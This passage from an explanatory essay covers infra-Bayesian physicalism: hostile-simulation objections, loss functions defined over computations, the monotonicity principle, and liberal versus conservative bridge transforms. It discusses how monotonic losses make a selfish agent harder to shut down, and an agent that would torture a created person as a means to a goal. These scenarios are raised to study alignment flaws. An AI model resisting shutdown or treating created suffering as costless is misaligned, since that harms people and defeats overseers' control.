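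The second part, which concerns rare but serious errors, is stronger. Even when the total loss is limited, a single error can be very large. With a limit of 1,000 bits, the learner could twice give the truth a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and one of those times could be when Kappa takes an irreversible step. To protect itself, the learner could act only when all plausible hypotheses agree, but if the true hypothesis may start 500 bits behind the leading one, the learner would have to check every hypothesis within that range, possibly around 2⁵⁰⁰ of them, and would hardly ever act.

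Kosoy credits Christiano with identifying the problem. She told Filan that building an AI that only makes forecasts would not remove the danger, because a false forecast can have irreversible consequences. Filan described a worse case, in which the simulators threaten disaster if the AI ever disobeys them. The AI always obeys, so it never finds out that the threat was empty.

The theorem by Ebtekar and colleagues also limits only the total loss, so it does not resolve this objection. Ordinary errors of this size should be rare, so the objection matters mainly to the extent that one takes hostile simulations seriously.

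### Whether Solomonoff's prior already includes physicalism

A defender of the older view could also argue that a Cartesian agent should be able to learn to reason as a physicalist. A selfish physicalist agent, whose loss depends only on its own experiences, behaves like a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior over observations, and Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable prior.

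Kosoy and Appel answer that the weight would be tiny for a capable agent. The physicalist prior makes predictions by finding where the agent's code runs, so its description has to include that code, and capable agents have long code. This follows from the Cartesian version of the intelligence score in the previous section, which measures how rarely a policy drawn at random from a baseline does as well as the agent. If the baseline is a simplicity prior and the agent's code takes K bits, the baseline picks the agent's own policy with probability at least about 2⁻ᴷ. That policy does as well as the agent, so the score cannot be much above K. An agent that scores 10,000 bits therefore needs about 10,000 bits of code, and it would need a great deal of data before it gave physicalism much weight.

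The argument also works in reverse. A physicalist hypothesis that imitates a Cartesian one must include the agent's code too, because it has to specify how the record of actions and observations depends on the agent's program. A capable physicalist agent therefore gives little weight to the idea that it is outside the world. Neither prior is a neutral starting point, because expressing one prior's hypotheses in the other adds a lot of complexity.

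There are ways around this barrier. Kosoy told Filan that a Cartesian agent with access to a computer might discover physicalism if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program. Even AIXI, which has no finite code, can be written as a short program for a computer with a halting oracle, a device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. She said that she and Appel were still somewhat confused about this. Agents with limited computing power don't need long code to be intelligent, but Kosoy and Appel suspect that a similar penalty might come from the size of the state space needed to translate between the two pictures.

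They also suggest measuring the length of hypotheses relative to the agent's own code, which would make the two priors roughly equivalent for selfish agents. The vantage point of Ebtekar and colleagues does much the same when it includes an AI's own code. But measuring length this way may bring back the towel problem. If mentioning the agent's code adds no length, then "physics changes wherever this program sees only black" is again a short addition to a hypothesis.

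### The five complaints

The table compares IBP with Müller's theory and with the theories that need an address, namely Solomonoff induction, Hutter's criterion, UDASSA and the self-predicting agent.

| Complaint | Theories with an address | Müller | IBP | Support for IBP's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long bridge rules | Remain, at a bounded cost | Part of L | No pointer, but physics must be linked to programs | Argument only |
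| The towel | Remains | A real chance of change | Costs about the length of the agent's code | Argument only |
| Origins and endings | Hutter's criterion helps with origins | Every state has a successor | Theories without the agent lose influence | Follows from the definitions, with exceptions |
| Hostile simulations | Remain | May shape the observer's real future | Weaker but still possible | Argument and a conjecture |
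| Values about unobserved things | No answer | No values | Loss refers to computations | Built into the definitions |

No theorem shows that an IBP agent learns faster or makes fewer serious mistakes than a Cartesian one. Any saving on bridge rules still depends on how many bits it takes to link quantum fields to programs, and those bits have not been counted.

IBP's treatment of the towel example is more convincing. A hypothesis in which physics changes after a blackout has to describe the camera in physical terms or mention the program that sees the black frames. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this lengthens the hypothesis by about the length of the agent's code. If the code is 100,000 bits long, the hypothesis starts with about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the weight of the one in which physics stays the same, compared with 2⁻¹⁵ for a Cartesian agent. An agent with shorter code is less protected from such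 hypotheses, and the estimate assumes a prior that nobody has yet defined.

Hostile simulations remain possible because Mu's universe runs Kappa's code too. Mu loses the advantage of a convenient place to read the observations, so the comparison depends more on which universe has simpler laws. Mu's laws may be simpler than ours. Kosoy and Appel expect that the hostile hypotheses will no longer be overwhelmingly likely, and that an algorithm that acts only when the leading hypotheses agree could therefore resist them.

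Kosoy also told Filan that she conjectured, but had not proved, a version of Aumann's agreement theorem for physicalist agents. The original theorem shows that people who start from the same prior and know each other's current opinions cannot keep disagreeing. Cartesian agents do not share a prior, because each describes the world from its own position. If physicalist agents in the same universe had to agree, an AI could not conclude that it was in a simulation while its users, with the same evidence, concluded that it was not.

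Unlike the other theories in the table, IBP expresses an agent's values as losses that refer to computations, whatever the physics turns out to be. In the 2021 version, however, an agent cannot prefer that a program not run.

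## Writing a loss function over computational facts

The formula for evaluating a policy contains a loss L(y, α), where y gives the output of every program and α is the set of computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish. Kosoy and Appel let L be any function of this pair. The practical problem is to write a loss for something a person might want, such as a long life, a healthy plant or a large amount of diamond. Their solution rests on the philosophical position that value belongs to the computations the universe runs, not to physical states or processes.

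### Why the loss does not refer to physical states

Every hypothesis has its own Φ, the set of physical states. If the loss were defined on Φ instead of on computational facts, for example with a low loss for states that contain many paperclips, an agent that adopted a better theory of physics would no longer have any values. This problem is called an ontological crisis.

Translating every Φ into one fixed vocabulary of valued things does not help, because the translation is another bridge rule. For example, Mu could translate a picture of our universe into the vocabulary of paperclips and write it onto the smallest components of its own universe, where a very short rule can read it.

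When the loss is defined on (y, α), the bridge transform translates every hypothesis into those terms by the same rule. Each hypothesis must still describe how its physics depends on the outputs of programs.

In her conversation with Filan, Kosoy gave examples of such losses. A selfish agent wants the universe to run the agent's source code on an input in which the agent is having a nice bath and eating something tasty. An agent that cares about others wants the universe to run programs that represent other people, or one large program that represents a whole society and the interactions within it. A paperclip maximizer picks a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined, and wants the universe to run simulations that contain a lot of them.

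### A selfish agent

A selfish agent starts with an ordinary Cartesian loss L(d), which scores each destiny d. Take again the agent with two actions, two observations and a horizon of 2, and give the four destinies that open with a these losses:

- "a, 0, a" has a loss of 0.2.
- "a, 0, b" has a loss of 0.5.
- "a, 1, a" has a loss of 0.9.
- "a, 1, b" has a loss of 0.6.

To turn L into a function of (y, α), Kosoy and Appel use the set X(y, α) of experienced histories. Each member is a history h followed by an action that the agent experiences taking after it, written ha. The physicalized loss is

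Lphys(y, α) = min over ha in X(y, α) of [max over destinies d that begin with ha of L(d)].

Each experienced history gets the loss of its worst continuation, and the experienced history with the lowest such number determines the result.

| What the universe runs | Worst continuation of each experienced history | Lphys |
|---|---|---|
| One full life, "a, 0, a" | "a": 0.9; "a, 0, a": 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A life that stops after the first action | "a": 0.9 | 0.9 |
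| Two copies, "a, 0, a" and "a, 1, b" | "a": 0.9; "a, 0, a": 0.2; "a, 1, b": 0.6 | 0.2 |

In every row, the opening action alone leaves all four destinies possible, so its worst continuation has a loss of 0.9. In the first row, the completed destiny's only continuation is itself, so it contributes its own loss of 0.2, which is the minimum. Similarly, Lphys equals the Cartesian loss for any agent with one full life, because every shorter stretch of that life could still have led to the destiny that occurred, so its worst continuation is at least as bad.

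In the second row, the recipe scores the part of the agent's life that never happens as if it had gone as badly as possible. If the agent saw a 0 just before stopping, the loss would still be 0.9 rather than 0.5, because an observation counts only if the universe also computes the agent's action in response to it. If the universe never runs the agent, X is empty and the formula needs a convention. The natural one is to assign the highest loss of any destiny, since an empty record rules out no destinies.

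In the third row, only the better-off copy affects the loss. If the second copy's destiny were "a, 1, a", with a loss of 0.9, the result would still be 0.2.

Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary. In the comments on the 2021 post, Kosoy said that a sum over programs would also be possible, and that they used a minimum because it seemed less extreme. If each copy contributed a gain of 1 minus its loss, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for the two copies and 0.8 for the single life. The 2021 framework does require that the loss never rise when more becomes manifest. Lphys meets this requirement because a smaller α can only add experienced histories to the minimum. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* drops it, so an agent with several copies could care about their average.

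A commenter on the 2021 post suggested building such a loss by summing value over all of space and time, or over the regions the agent's copies can still affect. Kosoy replied that space and time are the wrong variables because they belong to Φ. If an agent values seeing a red room, its loss depends on whether it sees one, not on where or when.

The minimum and maximum inside Lphys account for copies and unlived futures. The worst-case expectation separately accounts for uncertainty about the world. Under a distribution that gives the full life probability 0.75 and the interrupted life probability 0.25, the expected loss is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375.

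### States that the agent does not observe

Suppose an agent looks after a plant in a sealed greenhouse, and its only sensor always shows a blank. A loss function over observations can't distinguish a living plant from a dead one here. At each step the agent waters the plant or doesn't, and the weather is hot or mild. The plant dies if it goes without water in hot weather, and a dead plant stays dead.

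Kosoy and Appel's recipe for such cases needs four ingredients besides the agent:

- a set S of states, here "alive" and "dead";
- a set B of "nature's actions", here "hot" and "mild";
- an observation rule E, which gives the observation for each state;
- a transition program T, which takes a state, an action of the agent and an action of nature, and outputs the next state.

T is part of the definition of a state and makes no claim about physics. The loss L now scores complete records of the agent's actions, nature's actions, observations and states. A partial record, ending with an action of the agent, is admissible for (y, α) if it meets three conditions:

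1. Its actions and observations alone form an experienced history in X(y, α).
2. Every observation o in it matches the state s that it comes with, so o = E(s).
3. Wherever it goes from state s₁ to state s₂ through the agent's action a and nature's action b, T outputs s₂ on (s₁, a, b) in every member of α.

The last condition means that the universe has to run both the agent and the transition program on the relevant inputs. As before, each admissible record gets the highest loss of any complete record that begins with it, and the physicalized loss is the lowest of these values.

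In this example, the agent acts three times, with a state after each of its first two actions. The loss is 0 if the plant is alive in the second state and 1 otherwise. If the plant is healthy and the agent waters it in hot weather, what happens in the greenhouse depends on T's output for (alive, water, hot), which is "alive". The record in which the plant is alive in both states is therefore admissible, and the loss is 0. If the plant was dead from the start, the greenhouse runs T only on inputs that contain "dead". A record that begins with a living plant is admissible at first, because nothing comes before its first state, but it cannot reach a second state. Its worst continuation has a dead plant in the second state, so the loss is 1.

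Under this recipe, if the agent stops working after its second action, no admissible record reaches the second state, and the loss is 1 even if the plant thrives. An agent that wants the plant to outlive it needs a variant, which Kosoy and Appel mention briefly, in which T takes only a state and an action of nature. The agent then influences the plant only because the hypothesis links the outputs of the agent's code to the transitions that the universe runs.

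States as simple as "alive" and "dead" cause another problem. Suppose the agent neglects its plant in hot weather and the plant dies, while a neighbour neglects an identical plant in mild weather and it survives. The universe has then run T on (alive, no water, mild), with the output "alive". The agent did not water its plant either, so a record with mild weather and a living plant is admissible, and the agent's loss is 0. IBP tracks whether a program ran but not where, so a state has to describe enough of the surroundings to distinguish the agent's greenhouse from the neighbour's.

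### Gliders in the Game of Life

Kosoy and Appel use Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an unbounded grid, as an example of a world with its own laws. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Their example agent wants as many gliders as possible.

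The state of a cell after t steps depends on a block of 2t + 1 by 2t + 1 cells around it at the start. Let Nₜ be the set of positions in that block, counted from the cell in the middle, and let Tₜ be the program that computes the cell from the block. The loss L scores complete histories of the whole grid. The recipe looks for finite pieces of such histories that the universe has computed. A piece consists of a finite set C of cells, each with a time and a position, and a function h that gives each its state. It is admissible if it meets two conditions:

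1. C contains its own past. If the cell at position c and time t₂ is in C, then so is the cell at position c + v and time t₁, for every earlier time t₁ and every v in Nₜ with t = t₂ − t₁.
2. The universe has run the rule on it. For the same cells and times, the program Tₜ, applied to the states that h gives at time t₁, outputs h's state for the later cell in every member of α.

The loss then follows the usual pattern:

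Lc(y, α) = min over admissible (C, h) of [max over complete histories g that agree with h on C of L(g)].

A piece has to contain its own past, because otherwise there would be no earlier states to check it against. Suppose a designer took a 5 by 5 block of cells at step 100, showing a glider with its border of dead cells, and left out everything earlier. The glider would count as real even in a universe where nobody had ever run a step of Life. With its past included, such a block contains 445 cells at step 4 and about 1.46 million at step 100. Cells at step 0 have no past, so every starting arrangement passes the check. This fits an automaton with a fixed rule, where nature controls only the starting position, but it means that a sensible loss has to refer to later steps.

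The condition on the rule covers jumps of any length. A single step has only 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, so if the condition covered only single steps, anybody who computed a table of 512 entries would make every possible history of Life admissible. A jump of 100 steps takes a block of 40,401 cells as its input, and the table doesn't directly give its result. But if, under the hypothesis, 100 single steps always give the same result as one 100-step jump, the table determines the long jumps too. The recipe therefore works best for an agent that leaves open whether the two results agree, which is hard for an agent that understands the rules of Life.

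The definition also fails to count gliders. Suppose the universe has run a single glider for 100 steps, and we place a thousand copies of the piece of history containing it far apart on the grid. Every check on the copies uses the same programs with the same inputs as the original, so the combined piece is admissible and contains a thousand gliders. The same holds for any number of copies. If L is 1/(1 + n) for n gliders at step 100, one glider therefore brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0, and the agent has no reason to produce a second. The recipe for unobserved states avoids this problem if each state describes a whole finite grid, because a grid with one glider and a grid with a thousand are then different inputs.

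### Diamonds

A theory of physics, like a cellular automaton, has states and a rule for how they change, so Kosoy and Appel propose the same method for an agent that wants diamonds. The designer chooses a theory in which "diamond" has a meaning, writes programs that simulate the theory, and defines a loss on the theory's histories. Roughly, a history is real when the universe runs the programs that simulate it from its starting conditions. Where the theory is incomplete, the designer leaves part of its behaviour open, as with nature's actions.

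Defining the loss over computational facts is IBP's solution to the ontological crisis. Suppose the designer wrote the loss using a theory in which atoms are little balls, and the agent later learns quantum field theory. The loss still refers to the programs that simulate little balls, and those programs are still in Γ. The agent only has to use the bridge transform to find out whether a universe of quantum fields runs them.

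The solution works in theory, but Kosoy and Appel only outline it and give no worked example. One difficulty is that a real diamond follows the older theory only approximately. If the simulation computes positions to twenty digits and the world agrees with it to six, the physical state doesn't determine the simulation's full output, and the diamond realizes the program only in part or not at all. The designer would have to choose outputs coarse enough for real diamonds to match. The method may also inherit the counting problem, in which case one diamond would be as good as a million. A commenter asked what evidence there was that incomplete theories with Knightian uncertainty could be used to define losses. The post itself supports this only by analogy with cellular automata.

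Kosoy and Appel think that human preferences are similar to a wish for diamonds. Most of what people value involves other people and their relationships, so a person's loss function could refer to a "theory of people" implicit in the brain. Extracting that theory from a brain would be much harder than writing down the chemistry of carbon.

### Where the recipes stop

Kosoy and Appel left open how to handle a stochastic theory, one whose laws give only probabilities for what happens next. Every program in R has one output in each computational universe, but a stochastic law allows several next states, so the members of α have no single output to agree on. A designer can make a program deterministic by fixing its random bits. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does this in one of its examples of a computation, ChatGPT's reply to a question with every random bit set to 0. But treating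 the random bits as nature's actions discards the probabilities, which were part of the theory.

The recipes also assume that the agent knows its own loss function, which isn't true of an AI that has to learn what its user wants. Kosoy and Appel suggest adding the unknown loss to the hypothesis as a third variable beside y and x, but this leaves open how the bridge transform should treat that variable.

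Finally, a designer has to choose the theory that defines the valued thing. Diamond could be defined in classical terms, by its physical and chemical properties, or in quantum mechanical terms, by its molecular structure. The two definitions may agree in our universe and disagree in others. Kosoy and Appel compare this to Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the liquid called water has a different chemical make-up. They think the choice is a matter of definition, with no single right answer. That is reasonable for diamonds, but the choice can matter a great deal in practice because an agent may act on a definition in situations its designer never considered.

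### Whether only computations can matter

All these recipes assume that things have value only through computations. Filan tested this assumption with a preference that depends on physics, such as wanting chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that an IBP agent cannot, in a sense, have such a preference, because under computationalism a thing and a simulation of it are the same.

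Filan then described two worlds, a quantum one that contains a simulation of a classical world and a classical one that contains a simulation of a quantum world. If both run the same programs, they have the same y and the same α, so every loss function gives them the same value. Kosoy said this was about right.

Many people would object that they want a real forest, not a computer model of one. If simulated paperclips count as much as steel ones, a paperclip maximizer will make whichever kind takes fewer resources, and a designer who wanted steel paperclips may get a data centre running simulations of them. A simulated paperclip can't hold papers together, but a detailed enough simulation of a happy person may well be a happy person, so the assumption that simulations count is easier to accept for people than for objects.

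IBP leaves some room to prefer a real thing to a simulation of it. A history in which a forest grows differs from one in which a computer simulates a forest, so a loss on the whole history of a simulated world can favour the first. Kosoy and Appel mention a similar idea, a loss that counts only copies in "baseline reality". However, no loss can depend on whether that whole history is itself running inside something else.

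Kosoy acknowledged that people may find this objectionable, but said they may also find it liberating. She doubted that anyone should change how much they like trees or happy people on discovering that everything we know is a simulation running on some deeper layer of physics. An IBP agent's values would not change either. This reply works well against worries about what the universe is ultimately made of, but less well for the warehouse, where the customer's preference is about ordinary objects.

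The stance's second advantage is that it lets us compare what two agents want. In a Cartesian framework, an agent's loss is a function of what that agent sees and does. A person has eyes and hands, and an AI might have cameras and motors, so their losses have different domains and the claim that they are equal has no clear meaning. In IBP, both losses are functions of the same pairs (y, α), and they are equal if they give the same number for every pair.

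Selfish losses need extra care because Lphys depends on the agent's source code. Two agents that both follow the rule "maximize my own happiness" want different things. For an AI to share Alice's selfish loss, its loss function must refer to Alice's code rather than the AI's own, so somebody has to supply Alice's code or a good substitute.

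## Choosing between the two versions of the transform

An agent whose loss refers to computations should be able to prefer that some of them not run. For example, most people would want an AI to avoid running a detailed simulation of somebody in pain. With the 2021 bridge transform, an agent can't have this preference, because it can never conclude that a program is not running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which Marcus Ogren published in April 2025 with mathematics by Kosoy, calls the 2021 version the liberal transform and introduces a conservative one. With the conservative transform, an agent can conclude that a program is not running, but some of the properties that justified the original definition no longer hold.

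### Why any program might be running

Replacing some of the sets α in a member of Br(Θ) with smaller sets that still contain y makes more facts manifest, and the result also belongs to Br(Θ) (Proposition 2.4 of the 2021 post). This follows from the definition's second condition, which applies a function s to y and deletes the mass that leaves α. With smaller sets, the procedure deletes at least as much mass, so it produces a contribution below the earlier one, and Θ contains everything below its members.

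In the extreme case, α = {y} everywhere and every program runs. This is why, when the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 or 0.3 depending on a program's output, the probability that the program runs could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The upper limit is 1 for every other program too, because *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* proves that each member of Θ has a version in Br(Θ) with α = {y} everywhere.

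Kosoy and Appel accepted this because a closer look at the world may reveal more computation. For example, a lamp that doesn't depend on a program's output may sit beside a small screen that shows it. The same reasoning applies to any belief, since we can always imagine a richer description with a screen for every program. Any transform that respects added detail, keeps α within what the hypothesis considers possible, and gives back Θ when the agent discards α must therefore have this one-sidedness.

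### The monotonicity principle

Proposition 3.1 draws the consequence for losses. Define

Lmax(y, α) = max over α′ with y ∈ α′ ⊆ α of L(y, α′).

Under any belief that satisfies Proposition 2.4, L and Lmax have the same worst-case expectation, because the worst case can always move mass from α to whichever smaller set has the highest loss. Lmax never rises when more facts become manifest. Kosoy and Appel therefore required every loss to have this property, which they called the monotonicity principle. (The match between L and Lmax is exact only before the agent supposes a policy. The fair counterfactual can admit a pair with a large α and exclude one with a smaller α, since a smaller α makes the agent responsible for more histories.)

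Kosoy illustrated the principle with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. One program computes its action after seeing red, and another its action after seeing green. If we ignore dependences between the two programs, the universe can run neither, only one, or both. The principle requires the loss to be highest when the universe runs neither program and lowest when it runs both.

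Suppose this agent likes green rooms and finds red ones worse than no experience. The table gives hypothetical losses for the agent and the corresponding values of Lmax.

| What the universe runs | L, the loss the designer intended | Lmax |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last column, adding a red room never makes things worse. The agent still seeks green rooms but no longer avoids red ones, because it can never rule out that the universe already runs the red program somewhere.

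For a selfish agent, no outcome is worse than its own death, and another copy of itself can never make things worse, however miserable the copy's life. Kosoy and Appel noted that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. An agent that cares about others must regard the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and the creation of a separate world full of suffering as harmless at worst. A commenter pointed out that people easily imagine outcomes worse than death and asked how the framework could model them. Kosoy replied that she didn't know. A year after the original post, she called this the strongest objection to the framework and said every solution she knew of "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

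Kosoy and Appel had suggested four responses in 2021. They thought the most plausible was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists, in which case the theory would need an account of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. The second was that the formalism is wrong and needs repair. The third was that an agent can never be certain what follows its death, so a preference for death over a bad life might really be a belief that death leads to something else. The fourth was to accept the principle and its odd consequences.

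They also argued that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's loss might do little harm. It would choose a future worse than destruction over destroying everything, but they thought something must already have gone badly wrong if those were the only options. It might also settle a conflict between users by building each a separate world, even if one user's world contained things another considers atrocities.

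A critic on LessWrong described an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. Under the monotonicity principle, the torture adds no loss, because the same torture may already be happening somewhere unseen, so the agent does it. The problem therefore arises whenever harm is a means to something the agent wants, not only in choices about the end of the world. Kosoy replied that the principle depends on allowing for anything to be simulated somewhere. IBP allows for this because doing so makes hypotheses behave well when descriptions become more detailed. She conjectured that this matters for learning, but nobody knew whether it was necessary.

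Kosoy later developed the suggestion about human beings into a definition of "transcartesian" agents. Each hypothesis of such an agent includes a map from physical states to a record of what the user does and sees, and a loss on that record need not be monotonic. The map is a bridge rule for the user, so the agent could come to believe that it and the user are in a simulation. She did not count this as an alignment problem, because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling.

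### The conservative transform

The conservative transform, CBr(Θ), starts from the liberal one and removes the members that make facts manifest without need. It has four steps:

1. Compute Br(Θ) and keep only its maximal members. A member is maximal if enlarging any of its sets α, or adding mass to it, would take it outside Br(Θ).
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, replace y by s(y) in each maximal member and delete the mass on triples in which s(y) is not in α. Collect all the results.
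3. Take the closed convex hull, which adds every mixture of these contributions and every limit of such mixtures.
4. Add every contribution that lies below one already in the set, in the ordinary sense of having no more mass at any point.

The first step accounts for most of the transform's effect. The second ensures that the members of α are interchangeable in the result, and the others turn the result into an ultracontribution. Kosoy describes the transform as a postulate that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

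For the lamp, let q be the probability that the program outputs 0. For each q, exactly one probability distribution survives the first step:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0, realized | 0.6q | 0 |
| Output 0, unrealized | 0.3q | 0.1q |
| Output 1, realized | 0 | 0.6(1 − q) |
| Output 1, unrealized | 0.3(1 − q) | 0.1(1 − q) |

The "realized" entries always add up to 0.6. It is tempting to conclude that the upper probability that the program runs has fallen from 1 to 0.6, and this is correct as long as we consider only full probability distributions. But a worst-case expectation also covers contributions with missing mass, and some of these are maximal too. One of them has the following masses:

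- 27/35, or about 0.771, on output 0, realized, with the lamp on;
- 3/70, or about 0.043, on output 1, unrealized, with the lamp on;
- 0.1 on output 1, unrealized, with the lamp off.

These add up to about 0.914. The missing mass cannot go on "output 0, lamp off", because the function that always gives 0 already moves 0.1 there, the most Θ allows. Treating any of the 0.771 as unrealized also fails, because the function that swaps the outputs already uses the whole allowance for output 0 and so can't move any mass to output 1. The other masses are at the limits Θ sets when the outputs stay unchanged.

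No maximal contribution puts more than 27/35 on "realized", and the later steps cannot raise that maximum. By the definition of a worst-case expectation, the upper probability that the program runs is therefore 27/35, or about 0.77. The lower probability is still 0.6. For this lamp, both probabilities would be 0.6 if the first step kept only full probability distributions.

The difference between the two transforms is clearest when an agent can choose between this lamp and one that ignores the program:

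| Loss of 1 if the program | Lamp | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not run | depends on it | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| does not run | ignores it | 1 | 1 |
| runs | depends on it | 1 | 0.77 |
| runs | ignores it | 1 | 0 |

With either transform, an agent that wants the program to run prefers the lamp that depends on the program. An agent that wants to avoid running the program is indifferent between the lamps under the liberal transform, but under the conservative one it chooses the lamp that doesn't depend on the program.

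The two transforms agree in the first two rows because every member of Br(Θ) lies below some maximal member in the order that the first step uses, and a monotonic loss is at least as high at that maximal member. This still holds when the agent supposes a policy, because enlarging α makes the agent responsible for fewer histories and so cannot make a pair inconsistent with the policy. Therefore, if an agent's loss is non-negative and obeys the monotonicity principle, each policy's loss is the same under both transforms. The choice between them matters only to agents that want some facts not to be manifest.

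### Computationalist hypotheses

With the physical state discarded, the output of the conservative transform is a belief about pairs (y, α). *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses such beliefs as its basic objects. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution Λ on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions:

1. Λ puts mass only on pairs in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, replacing y by s(y) in a member of Λ, and deleting the mass that leaves α, gives another member of Λ.

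Under the second condition, an agent cannot be sure of a program's output unless the universe runs something that determines it. If Λ allows computational universe 1 together with α = {1, 2, 3}, it must also allow universes 2 and 3 with the same α. Kosoy's rough interpretation is that if the output of P determines whether Q runs, then P has to run as well, and that logically equivalent programs either all run or none do.

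Seven propositions establish that this definition fits the transforms and is convenient to work with:

- Proposition 1 gives an equivalent test. Treat α as the physical state, so that (y, α) becomes (y, α, α), and check that the result lies in the liberal transform of Λ.
- Proposition 2 says that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis once the physical state is discarded.
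- Proposition 3 says that applying the conservative transform to a computationalist hypothesis gives the same hypothesis back. It follows that the transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis.
- Proposition 4 makes the point about P and Q precise. Suppose Q runs exactly when P outputs 0. If α left open whether P outputs 0, the second condition would pair the same α with both possibilities, although α already settles whether Q runs. So α must settle whether P outputs 0. If P has only two possible outputs, this means that P runs.
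- Propositions 5 to 7 say that intersections, convex hulls of two hypotheses, and finite weighted averages of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses.

The last group matters because an agent has to average its hypotheses after transforming them. By contrast, combining hypotheses that met the 2021 condition did not always give another that met it. Ogren calls these properties weak evidence that the definition is natural. That seems fair, because several of them follow quickly from the second condition being linear.

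### What the agent loses

The conservative transform no longer respects refinement. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows this with a minimal example, in which Γ = {1, 2} and there is only one physical state. Under total uncertainty about y, the conservative transform allows only α = {1, 2}, so the agent is certain that nothing in the physical world depends on the output. If the agent's belief narrows to y = 1, the transform gives α = {1}, so the output is manifest. The agent has become less uncertain, yet its new belief contains a possibility that the old one excluded. The liberal transform allows α = {1} even under total uncertainty.

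More detail about physics has the same effect. A theory that mentions only a lamp unaffected by the program implies that the program certainly does not run, and a theory that adds the screen implies that it certainly does. Leaving out a program can also reverse the answer. In the earlier example of a lamp that is lit exactly when two programs give different outputs, the conservative transform implies that the first program certainly does not run if the agent ignores the second, but that it certainly runs if the agent treats the second program's output as part of the physical state. The conservative transform therefore violates an ordering of the three ways to treat a second program, which Kosoy (2021) proves for the liberal transform in the second appendix of proofs to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

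Averaging hypotheses too early is also more dangerous with the conservative transform. In the example of the two opposed lamps, the program certainly runs, and the liberal transform of the average at least allows for this. The conservative transform of the average contains only one full distribution in which the output is 0, and in that distribution the program certainly does not run.

These failures weaken the guarantee of worst-case reasoning. An agent that dislikes the program calculates a loss of 0 for the lamp that ignores it, but the actual loss is 1 if the agent's theory has left out a screen that shows the output. "Conservative" therefore describes how readily the transform counts a program as running, and an agent that uses it is less cautious about harm it has not modelled. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair based on the convex hull of the maximal members, but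 set it aside because it spoils refinement, which they expected to make it harder for the agent to learn.

### Which results carry over

The 2021 theorems still hold for the liberal transform, which remains the first step in computing the conservative one. The table shows which of these theorems also hold for the conservative transform.

| Property | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding α gives back Θ | yes | yes |
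| α stays within what Θ considers possible | yes | yes |
| A second application adds nothing | yes | yes |
| Upper probability of "unrealized" is 1 minus the total variation distance | yes | yes |
| A narrower belief has a narrower transform | yes | no |
| A more detailed description has a narrower transform | yes | no |
| The average of the transforms lies inside the transform of the average | yes | no |
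| Supposing a fact before or after gives the same result | yes | not proved |

The two transforms give the same worst-case expectation for any non-negative monotonic loss, so results about these expectations carry over without a new proof. This includes results about the selfish loss Lphys, which takes the loss of the best-off copy. Losses that average over copies, or that count a bad life as worse than none, need a new analysis, as does the quantum theory, where several proofs use the monotonicity principle.

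The liberal transform suits an agent that only has things to promote, and it is safer when the agent's description of physics may be incomplete. An agent that has to avoid running certain programs needs the conservative transform, but it can trust a result that a program isn't running only if the description of physics includes everything that might depend on that program. A fundamental theory of physics might come close to meeting this condition, while a theory of tables and chairs would not. Even with a fundamental theory, Kosoy expects that an agent could learn with confidence that a program runs but not that it doesn't.

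## Checking that ordinary agents come out as a special case

Some worlds contain an agent with fixed channels, or something close to one. A chess program, for example, receives its opponent's moves and returns its own, and for most purposes nothing else about it matters. The Cartesian theory already assigns a loss to each policy in such a world, and IBP should assign the same loss. Kosoy and Appel treat this agreement as an important sanity test, and most of the proofs in Kosoy's second appendix concern it.

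### Translating a Cartesian environment

A Cartesian environment is a rule that gives, for each policy, a probability distribution over destinies. To turn it into a physicalist hypothesis, Kosoy and Appel make three choices:

- The programs in R are the agent's responses to histories, one program per history, so a computational universe is a policy.
- The physical states in Φ are the destinies.
- The hypothesis Θ is total uncertainty over policies joined to the environment. The agent does not know which policy its code carries out, but it knows how likely each destiny is under each policy.

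Θ has the same form as the lamp hypothesis, with the policy in place of the program's output and the destiny in place of the lamp.

The agent from the earlier example has two actions, two observations and a horizon of 2, which gives 32 policies and 8 destinies. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin after the first action and shows 0 or 1. As before, the losses for destinies that start with a are 0.2 for "a, 0, a", 0.5 for "a, 0, b", 0.9 for "a, 1, a" and 0.6 for "a, 1, b". The policy that starts with a, then does a after 0 and b after 1, has a Cartesian loss of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. IBP has to reproduce this number.

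### One measure for all policies

The environment seems to need 32 distributions, one for each policy, but a single list of 8 numbers is enough. Give each destiny d a weight m(d) = ½. To get the distribution for a policy, keep the weights of the destinies that are consistent with it and set the others to 0. Each policy is consistent with 2 destinies, one for each result of the coin, so the weights it keeps add up to 1. (Each destiny is consistent with 8 policies, and 32 × 2 = 8 × 8.)

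The 8 weights add up to 4, so m is not a probability distribution. Kosoy and Appel call it a polycontribution. In general, given a relation Q between policies and destinies, a polycontribution is a non-negative function m on destinies with

Σ m(d) ≤ 1 for every policy π,

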